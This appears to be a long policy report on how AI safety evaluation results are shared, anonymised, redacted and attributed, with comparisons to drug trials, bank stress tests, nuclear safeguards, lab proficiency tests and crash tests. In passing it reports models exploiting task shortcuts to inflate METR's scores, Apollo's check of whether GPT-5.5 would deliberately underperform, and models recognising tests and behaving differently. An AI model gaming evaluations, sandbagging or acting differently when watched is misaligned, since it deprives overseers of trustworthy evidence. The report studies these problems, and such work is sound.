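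Isaac and colleagues write that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The second claim needs some qualification, because the enclave ran in Google's own cloud and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The usual protection assumes that the cloud company is separate from the parties with secrets at stake, but here AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from Google itself.

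Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and two other gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not fully inspect Google's code for running the model, because parts of it were proprietary. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. None of this suggests that Google read the questions. The pilot made reading them much harder, especially by accident, but not impossible. An independent cloud provider and fully inspectable code would give evaluators a stronger guarantee.

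Scale is another obstacle, because the pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden, which could make the method expensive for small developers and evaluators.

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't show that the questions were good or the grading fair. It also wouldn't prove that the tested model was the one customers use, since a developer could upload a safer version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography might eventually prove the tested and deployed models match.

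Using an enclave doesn't determine who learns the results either. AVERI graded the answers from its own test and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public learned that Gemini had been tested, but not how safe the model was.

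## How should shared results be reported and attributed?

Shared results should normally name the developer, the model version and the test conditions. Evaluators should leave out only details that would help someone cause harm or train on the test. Averages and code names protect developers less than they seem to, because few companies build the most capable models.

### Four ways to report a result

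Suppose developers A to E take a pooled safety test on which higher scores are better, and they score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. The custodian could report these results in four ways:

| Form | What the public sees | What it protects | What an outsider can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | "E scored 40" | The test questions, if the custodian hides them | Why E scored 40, unless the custodian also reports the conditions |
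| Coded | "Model 5 scored 40" | The developer's reputation | Whose model to avoid |
| Average | "The industry averaged 60" | Individual scores | Whether any model is dangerous |
| Confidential | Nothing, or only that the test took place | Scores and trade secrets | How the model did, and whether anyone acted on it |

An average can show industry-wide trends, such as whether models are getting safer each year. It is a poor way to find a dangerous model, since five models that each score 60 have the same average as four that score 75 and one that scores 0. The custodian could partly fix this by also publishing the lowest score without naming the developer, though readers might then suspect all five developers.

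Coded results, such as "Model A" and "Model B" in the third international joint exercise, are useful to researchers who study the test itself, because they need to see how much scores vary but not whose they are. However, readers can sometimes identify who is behind a code. If a developer has advertised its score of 80, readers can find that score in the coded list, and if the custodian keeps the same codes next year, they will recognise the developer's next score too.

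A coded list can also unravel if the custodian lets developers claim their scores. A has a reason to claim the 80, then B has a reason to claim the 70, and so on, so the codes may only delay attribution.

A confidential result can still lead a developer to fix its model, or a government to press for a fix. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends matching what is shared to the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities. A custodian could therefore name E when publishing its score and send the successful attacks only to E.

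The Canadian guidance calls withholding dangerous details "selective disclosure". This differs from selective reporting, because the evaluator withholds methods that anyone could misuse, not scores that embarrass the developer.

### Why an average of five hides so little

Suppose the custodian publishes only the average, 60. E then leaves the regime, and the other four models average 65. Anyone can now calculate E's score:

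5 × 60 − 4 × 65 = 300 − 260 = 40

A public participation table makes this easier, because it identifies E as the developer that left.

Rounding gives little protection. If the custodian rounds both averages to whole numbers, E's score must still be between 35.5 and 44.5. Adding random noise works better because the calculation magnifies it. If the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in E's calculated score has a standard deviation of about 13. But this noise would also hide a real change of a point or two in the industry's average.

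The calculation assumes that the other four scores haven't changed. If those developers submit new models in the second round, the answer could be badly wrong, and readers might blame E for a score it never got.

Members can work out more than outsiders. A knows its own score, so it can calculate that its four rivals average 55. If four members compare scores, they can work out the fifth exactly, and in a regime with two members, each can work out the other's score from the average. Extreme averages also narrow the range of possible individual scores. If five models average 96 out of 100, none can have scored below 80.

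Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for industries with few companies. They commonly use a minimum-group-size rule, withholding any figure with too few contributors. The minimum is often three, though some offices set it higher. Many also use a dominance rule, withholding a total if the largest one or two contributors account for too much of it, such as 85% for the top two.

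Five developers would meet a minimum group size of three but not one of ten. If three of them skipped an optional test, only two scores would remain, too few for even the lower minimum. Meeting the minimum isn't enough either, since the groups of five and four in the example both have more than three members. Statistical offices therefore also check whether someone could subtract a new figure from one they have already published.

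Totals can easily break a dominance rule, but a simple average of test scores rarely does, because every model counts equally. Suppose the five developers report 100 safety incidents, of which A had 70, B had 20 and the others had 10 between them. A and B account for 90% of the total. B can subtract its own 20 and conclude that A had at most 80, which is within 15% of the true number. A statistical office might merge this total with one for a related industry, but a regime with five members may have nothing to merge it with.

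### What competition law allows

Developers may have a legal reason to prefer pooled results. Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. The main cases concern prices, wages and sales. Publishing a safety score for a released model carries much less legal risk.

The risk grows when rivals privately exchange results for unreleased models, especially if they also share costs or launch dates. A developer that learns its rivals are months behind may raise its prices or spend less on improving its own model. An agreement to delay a model because of its score is more serious because it directly limits what companies sell.

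In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition, considering how concentrated the market is and how recent and specific the information is. Companies have long found such exchanges easier to defend when the data is aggregated. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and statistics on past sales.

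In 1993, American competition authorities created a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and revised it in 1996. Other industries widely copied its conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. Five AI developers with equal weight would barely meet the numerical conditions, and if one skipped a test, the remaining four would not meet them.

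The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software can make even old, aggregated data useful to competitors. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Aggregation still reduces the legal risk, but meeting the old numerical conditions no longer guarantees protection.

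Developers can also reduce the antitrust risk in other ways. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and testing, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government. Developers can also ask the Justice Department how it would treat a planned exchange. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Many AI safety findings are similarly technical, so the same reasoning may apply to them.

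The EU's main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat aggregated data as less risky if individual companies' figures are hard to identify, but they set no minimum group size. In July 2024, in a case about Portuguese banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that exchanging information can be illegal even without proof that it affected the market.

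Under both systems, publishing named results is probably safer than circulating anonymous ones among rivals, because customers can use public results too. For unreleased models, a custodian can avoid most of the risk by giving each developer only its own score.

### Working out what caused a score

A named score can still mislead readers about its cause, because it depends on the set-up as well as the model.

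Sometimes a report doesn't even make clear which model was tested. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that didn't clearly specify the version. METR's Lucas Sato later said in an online comment that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that this would have been good to specify.

The same model version can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may use a compressed copy of the model, limit how much text it can take in, or set it up incorrectly. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but an accurate result will look faulty if the developer's published score is inflated.

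Safeguards can also lower a capability score, because a model may refuse tasks it could do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting how many results were affected by refusals.

Test scores can depend as much on tools and effort as on the model. OpenAI cites hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so even the best score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the software around it condensed its earlier work to keep the important parts during long tasks.

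The evaluator's judgement can change a result too. METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Both figures come from the same runs, so readers need to know which successes METR rejected and why.

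A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

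Evaluators sometimes disagree because they are making different claims. OpenAI distinguishes between claims about the most a model can do, how two models compare under the same conditions, and how well a model's safeguards resist attack. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should give it the tools that suit it best. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either the same tools for every model or a standard set chosen in advance.

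OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible common tool for comparing coding agents. A rival could reasonably object, since Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in their 2025 exchange. Running every model with several companies' software would show whether the ranking depends on the software.

The shared baseline in the third joint exercise's hacking tests made it easier to tell what caused a change in score. If evaluators change only the number of attempts and the score rises, they can attribute the rise to the extra attempts rather than the model. If they also change the tools, they can't tell which change mattered.

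A bad translation or a grader's weak grasp of the language can also change a score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the exercise as a step towards a common approach to multilingual safety testing.

A small difference between two models' scores may be due to chance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

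According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that reports should include uncertainty and describe each evaluation separately. That is a good reason not to publish only an overall safety score, since readers couldn't see which test had changed it. The members have not agreed on how much information to share or how flexible report templates should be.

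### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence".

In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

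On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. It described three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only evaluator at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much more access.

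Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV reports that these are off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as subject to redaction. The difference matters because METR can warn readers about evidence it has seen but can't publish, whereas it may not know what is missing if it never sees the evidence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details because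 evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

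Apollo has less freedom with what it hears from OpenAI employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account that only its employees could provide.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar rules on redaction and adds a stricter one. Transluce's staff can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they will have access to at least one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

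This restriction could hide the most important results, because a developer's newest and most capable models are often internal. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users far more than released models do, it would tell the committee but not the public. But Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

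Companies may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense if a report would reveal a way around safeguards. It is harder to justify if the finding would not help attackers, particularly when customers are already using the model.

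### The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic

METR's separate study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models had looser redaction terms than the embedded arrangement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026.

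METR was able to publish its main conclusions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It referred to unreleased models by codes such as "Model 2" rather than by Anthropic's internal names. The public could therefore learn about models it couldn't yet use, which OpenAI's terms with Transluce don't allow.

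METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that this evidence was redacted and indicate where its conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

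The safety argument is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's pace could help its rivals too. But commercial secrecy would justify many of the same redactions, so readers can't tell which reason explains each one.

METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". For example, it found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly slow Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's view had changed during the study, and it warned that it might have missed some bottlenecks, but outside experts can't look for them without the redacted analysis.

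Redactions do less damage when the hidden evidence is straightforward. Sato reported that METR had also removed material from its GPT-5 evaluation, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, without affecting its conclusions or tone. In the Anthropic study, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently from METR.

METR's access still gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of an August report with the private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

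*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for claims whose evidence can't be made public. If independent reviewers can examine the evidence confidentially, the claim gets strong but qualified support. If even confidential review is impossible, nobody should use the claim to justify releasing a model. The rules are meant for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but they could also apply to a testing regime.

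By this standard, METR's conclusions deserve considerable weight, because METR examined the evidence independently. They would deserve more if a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish whether it agreed. Anthropic could allow this without disclosing the redacted material to its rivals.

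## What happened in other fields that allowed partial participation?

Partial participation did the most damage where participants could decide what to leave out after seeing their results. Medical journals left out many unfavourable antidepressant trials, which made the drugs look more effective than they were. A German bank avoided an official failing mark by withdrawing from a stress test once it knew it would fail. Nuclear inspectors, laboratory regulators and car testers have coped better with partial participation, though each relies on something that AI testing often lacks.

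### Clinical trials that never reached the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, including the failures. But for decades, companies could decide trial by trial whether to publish those results in a medical journal. Doctors mostly read the journals, so the regulator and the public could end up with very different impressions of the same drug.

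Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two pictures in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They took the FDA's reviews of 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a publication that matched each study. As NEJM Clinician reports, journals had published nearly all of the studies that the FDA considered positive and fewer than half of the others:

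| FDA's judgement | Studies | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the studies positive, but among the published studies, 48 out of 51, or 94%, appeared positive. The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, but the published studies overstated the drugs' effect by about a third.

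Missing studies explain only about half of the gap between 51% and 94%. If the journals had reported the 11 recast studies as the FDA judged them, 37 of the 51 published studies would have been positive, or 73%. Before rounding, omission added 21.2 percentage points and misreporting added 21.6. A public list of trials would have exposed the 23 missing studies, but readers would have needed the original results to see that the other 11 were misreported.

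Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had kept bad results to themselves or journals had rejected them as uninteresting, but the effect on readers was the same.

Registration was the main remedy. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials whose organisers had not registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law required organisers to register most trials of drugs and medical devices, except the earliest-stage ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov. It also required them to report results for many of these trials, normally within a year of the end of the main data collection.

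Compliance has been mediocre. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by then. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals did, which suggests that many of the missing results came from neglect rather than concealment.

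Reporting has still improved. When Turner and other researchers repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, they found that journals had accurately reported about half of the unfavourable trials, up from 3 out of 36. Registration probably helped, since anyone can now see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it. But journals and companies also faced other pressure to change, so we can't tell from the comparison how much registration helped.

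A register works less well for AI tests because they are much easier to hide than clinical trials. A trial takes months or years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run an automated test in-house in a few days and, if the score is poor, adjust the model and register only the next attempt.

In the antidepressant case, selective publication misled doctors and patients about how well the drugs worked. It didn't deceive the FDA, which saw the unfavourable studies before it approved the drugs. No AI regulator has a comparable record of every developer's tests.

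### The German banks that kept their bond holdings private

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and regulators usually express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published results for 91 banks, which held 65% of the EU's banking assets. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), seven banks fell below the 6% pass mark in the harshest scenario, and together they needed another €3.5 billion. Many investors found this sum implausibly low. The Irish Times' *German banks derided for not publishing debt* reports that market expectations had ranged from €30 billion to €100 billion.

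Investors were especially worried about government bonds, because Greece had come close to default that spring. But the test assumed that no government would default, and it applied price falls only to the bonds that banks held for trading, not to those they meant to keep. Citigroup estimated that 24 banks would have failed if the test had covered all their government bonds, ForexLive reported.

The banks were therefore also supposed to publish their holdings of each country's bonds, so that anyone could work out the losses under harsher assumptions. CEBS later called these disclosures "an essential component of the exercise", in a statement reproduced by ForexLive. A bank that published its test result but not its bond holdings left out the information investors wanted most.

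Six of the 14 German banks withheld their holdings. Every other bank in the exercise published them except Greece's ATEbank, which had failed the test. CEBS said that all the banks and their supervisors had agreed to publish. German officials replied that they had no legal power to force the banks to do so. The officials also had little freedom to publish the figures themselves, because the European Union's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) allowed supervisors to reveal confidential information only in a form that didn't identify individual banks, with a few exceptions such as criminal cases.

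CEBS publicly criticised the six banks, and analysts said the missing figures would make people suspect they had something to hide. By late Monday, three days after the results came out, five of the six had disclosed at least some figures, according to City A.M.'s *German lenders release PIIGS stats but Deutsche Bank is quiet*. Deutsche Bank followed on Tuesday.

Exposures varied widely among the six silent banks, so readers could infer little from a bank's silence. Hypo Real Estate reported about €73 billion of exposure to Portugal, Italy, Ireland, Greece and Spain, the countries that worried investors most. It had also failed the test, with a capital ratio of 4.7% according to BaFin, the German financial regulator. Landesbank Berlin had only €1 billion of exposure to the same countries. Deutsche Bank had about €10.6 billion after adjustments, but its capital ratio of 9.7% was well above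 the pass mark. Investors who assumed the worst about all six would have been roughly right about Hypo Real Estate but badly wrong about Landesbank Berlin.

Common reporting rules also mattered. Deutsche Bank's new figures were more than double those it had released in May using its own risk models, according to City A.M.'s *Investment banking drags on Deutsche*. The bank's earlier voluntary disclosure had therefore been a poor substitute for the common format.

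The 84 banks that published seem to have given investors useful information, even with six banks' figures missing. On the Monday after publication, shares in the tested banks rose by an average of 4.68% more than market movements would predict, according to *Short term stock market effects* (2012). The extra gain over the week was 5.31%. These averages can't isolate the effect of the six banks' silence, which was already ending on the Monday.

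The weakness of the EU bank stress tests probably did more harm than the gaps in participation. *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012) points out that Allied Irish Bank passed in 2010 and later needed a bailout. Full participation by the German banks would not have made that result more accurate.

### What changed in 2011, and the bank that withdrew

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in January 2011 and ran the next test that year, counting only higher-quality capital and setting the pass mark at 5%. Bischof and Daske (2012) report in *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions* that publishing bond holdings, previously encouraged, also became mandatory. Ellahie counted 3,200 reported data points in the 2011 test, up from 142 in 2010.

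The prospect of publication gave banks a reason to fix problems in advance. According to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), 20 banks would have failed based on their finances at the end of 2010. The EBA let banks count capital raised by the end of April 2011, and after the tested banks raised about €50 billion, only eight failed.

But a bank could still withdraw. Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen (Helaba) learned that it would fail because the EBA would not count €1.92 billion of a type of capital common among German public banks. It then refused to let the EBA publish its data. The Irish Times ran the headline *All 12 approved as Helaba withdraws*, and the Bundesbank's *12 German participating banks pass EU-wide bank stress test* (2011) reported much the same thing, although 13 German banks had taken part. The published results therefore showed a German pass rate of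 100%, when the rate under the EBA's rules was 12 out of 13.

Helaba had some grounds for its objection. According to the BBC's *German bank Helaba 'to pull out of stress tests'*, it said the EBA had first agreed to count the disputed capital and then changed its mind. Helaba put its ratio at 6.8% with that capital included. A participant may object to a rule change without having anything to hide, but readers could have judged Helaba's objection more easily if the bank had let the EBA publish the official result next to it.

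Withdrawing kept an official failing result for Helaba out of the EBA's published tables, but it didn't keep the failure secret. The public knew which banks were in the sample, and The Local (2011) reported that Helaba's spokesman conceded the bank had failed under the EBA's conditions. The bank also posted its own calculation on the EBA's standard form.

*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that the 2011 test was the only EU-wide one with a significantly negative market reaction, despite greater disclosure. The debt crisis was getting worse at the time, so investors may have been reacting to bad news about the banks and not to the test. Candelon and Sy suggest that how authorities govern a test can matter more to investors than how much data they publish.

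Disclosure seems to have had a lasting effect on the banks' own reporting. Bischof and Daske examined 2,012 quarterly and half-yearly reporting periods from 2009 to 2011 and found that, after each exercise, the tested banks became more likely than other financial companies to publish the same kinds of information voluntarily. For example, when the December 2011 exercise covered indirect exposure to government debt, the tested banks started including it in their next reports. The banks with the worst test results also cut their exposure to risky government debt, though pressure from regulators may explain some of that.

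The legal obstacle took longer to remove. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) kept the general duty of secrecy but stated that this duty does not prevent supervisors from publishing stress test results. A bank in Helaba's position could no longer rely on the duty to keep its result out of the official tables. In 2025 the EBA published individual results for 64 banks, which held 75% of the EU's banking assets.

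Supervisors could see the silent banks' books throughout and could order them to raise capital, so the dispute was only over what the public would learn. When an AI developer skips a test, often nobody outside the company has the result. Banks also depend on lenders who can withdraw money within days if they become suspicious, whereas an AI developer's customers may not notice a missing safety score for months, if ever.

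Banks have a better argument for secrecy than AI developers in one respect, because a bad stress test result can itself cause a bank to fail by frightening its lenders. A developer may lose customers over a bad deception score, but the score doesn't make the model more deceptive.

### Nuclear inspectors and the limits of their conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries have accepted very different amounts of inspection, and the agency words its yearly conclusions to match:

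| Agreement | Who has one | What it covers | What inspectors can conclude if they find no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, facilities and other items listed | The listed items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Facilities that the country offers and the IAEA selects | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left inspection as the agreement allows |
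| Comprehensive | Nearly all other countries | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with an additional protocol | Most countries with a comprehensive agreement | The same material, with more information and wider access for inspectors | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use, if there is also no sign of undeclared material |

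In September 2022, 181 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*. Three members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still had no such agreement at the end of 2024, although the treaty requires one. The IAEA drew no conclusion about those three, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

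The item-specific agreements show why the wording of a finding matters. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons. The agency can truthfully report that a listed Indian reactor remained in peaceful use, but that finding doesn't cover India's weapons programme. A newspaper that shortened it to "inspectors find India's nuclear material in peaceful use" would be badly wrong.

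The five countries with voluntary offers have even more choice. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the country decides which facilities to offer, and the agency then selects some of them. The country can also withdraw material from inspection under the terms of its agreement. The IAEA therefore checks only that no material left without proper notice, and it makes no claim about facilities it didn't select.

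These inspections are useful even though everyone knows the five countries have nuclear weapons. For instance, the agency can check and seal a shipment before it leaves for a country without weapons, which is easier than checking it on arrival. The voluntary offers also reduced resentment over unequal obligations, though they didn't make the obligations equal. When countries were negotiating the treaty in the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American and British competitors.

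Comprehensive agreements also had a gap. Iraq had such an agreement, yet the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme there in 1991, after the Gulf War. Inspectors had concentrated on the material that Iraq declared, so an accurate finding about that material gave false reassurance about the whole country. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors should check whether a country's declarations are complete as well as correct, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). The additional protocol followed in 1997 and gave inspectors more information and access to more places.

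An AI developer could create the same problem by putting every model it declares through every test, but not declaring a more capable model that it uses only internally. Its row in a participation table would look complete. A custodian that had seen only the declared models could describe them accurately, but it couldn't say that the developer had no dangerous model.

Checking for undeclared AI models is probably harder than checking for undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium and plutonium, and detect tiny traces of them. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original intact, and a model can gain new abilities after a test if someone gives it better tools. Training a large model requires many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors might be able to monitor both, but they would learn little from this about what the model can do.

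The nuclear bargain would also be strange to copy. It lets the countries with the most dangerous technology keep it from inspectors because they already had it when the treaty was written. A regime meant to find dangerous AI models needs access to the most capable developers' models first.

### Medical laboratories that may do only what they have tested

The regulator of American medical laboratories accepts gaps in participation without letting anyone benefit from them. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a laboratory that runs anything beyond the simplest tests on patients must take part in proficiency testing. Three times a year, an approved organisation sends it samples, usually five at a time. The laboratory must test them as it would patients' samples, without knowing the correct results.

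Federal rules list the substances and types of test this covers, such as glucose, cholesterol and lead in blood. A laboratory has to join only for the ones it measures for patients. A laboratory that never measures lead can skip the lead samples without anyone wondering why, because no patient depends on its lead results. If it starts offering lead tests, it has to join that part too.

Once a laboratory has joined, skipping a round normally counts as a score of zero, so a laboratory that expects to do badly gains nothing by staying away. There are narrow exceptions, such as when the laboratory had stopped testing patients at the time and gave notice. The usual pass mark is 80%, or four correct samples out of five, but for blood group tests it is 100%, because giving a patient the wrong blood can be fatal.

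The penalties are similarly specific, so a laboratory that fails on lead can lose permission to measure lead and still measure glucose. If a laboratory fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, the regulator can order it to retrain staff or suspend its testing for the substance or area it failed. A suspended laboratory must wait at least six months and pass two consecutive rounds before it can resume that testing.

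The penalty for cheating can be much heavier. Laboratories are not allowed to compare answers before the deadline or send their samples to another laboratory, and one that deliberately does either can lose its whole certificate. This seems sensible, because poor work on one substance is weak evidence about a laboratory's work on others, while dishonesty casts doubt on every result it has reported.

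Even this regime can't guarantee that test results reflect ordinary work. Staff can usually recognise a proficiency sample and may take more care with it, although the rules forbid special treatment. AI evaluators similarly worry that models may behave better when they detect a test.

Limiting permission to what was tested is harder for AI because a general-purpose model doesn't come in separate parts. A laboratory without permission to measure lead doesn't have to buy the equipment for it, but a developer that skips the biology test can't easily sell a model that knows no biology. The developer could block biology questions or sell the model only for a narrow use, such as sorting invoices. However, a user might get around the block, and a thief who copied the model's weights could ignore it.

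The comparison works better for approved uses than for dangerous abilities. A hospital could refuse to use a model for diagnosis until it had passed a test of diagnostic skill, and still use it to schedule appointments. A developer that skipped the test would lose the hospital's business for diagnosis, and the hospital could impose this penalty without a new law. No customer could do the same for a biology test of weapons risk, because the danger comes from people who would use the ability without asking anyone's permission.

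### Cars that testers can buy

Euro NCAP, which is backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published crash test ratings since 1997. Cars must meet legal safety standards before they can be sold in Europe, but no law requires carmakers to cooperate with Euro NCAP. If a carmaker won't supply a car, Euro NCAP can buy one from a dealer and crash-test it.

A carmaker that declines to take part gives up its chance to help with the test, but it can't prevent a bad rating. In 2017, for example, Euro NCAP gave zero stars to the Fiat Punto, an old design that was still on sale and that few carmakers would have volunteered for testing.

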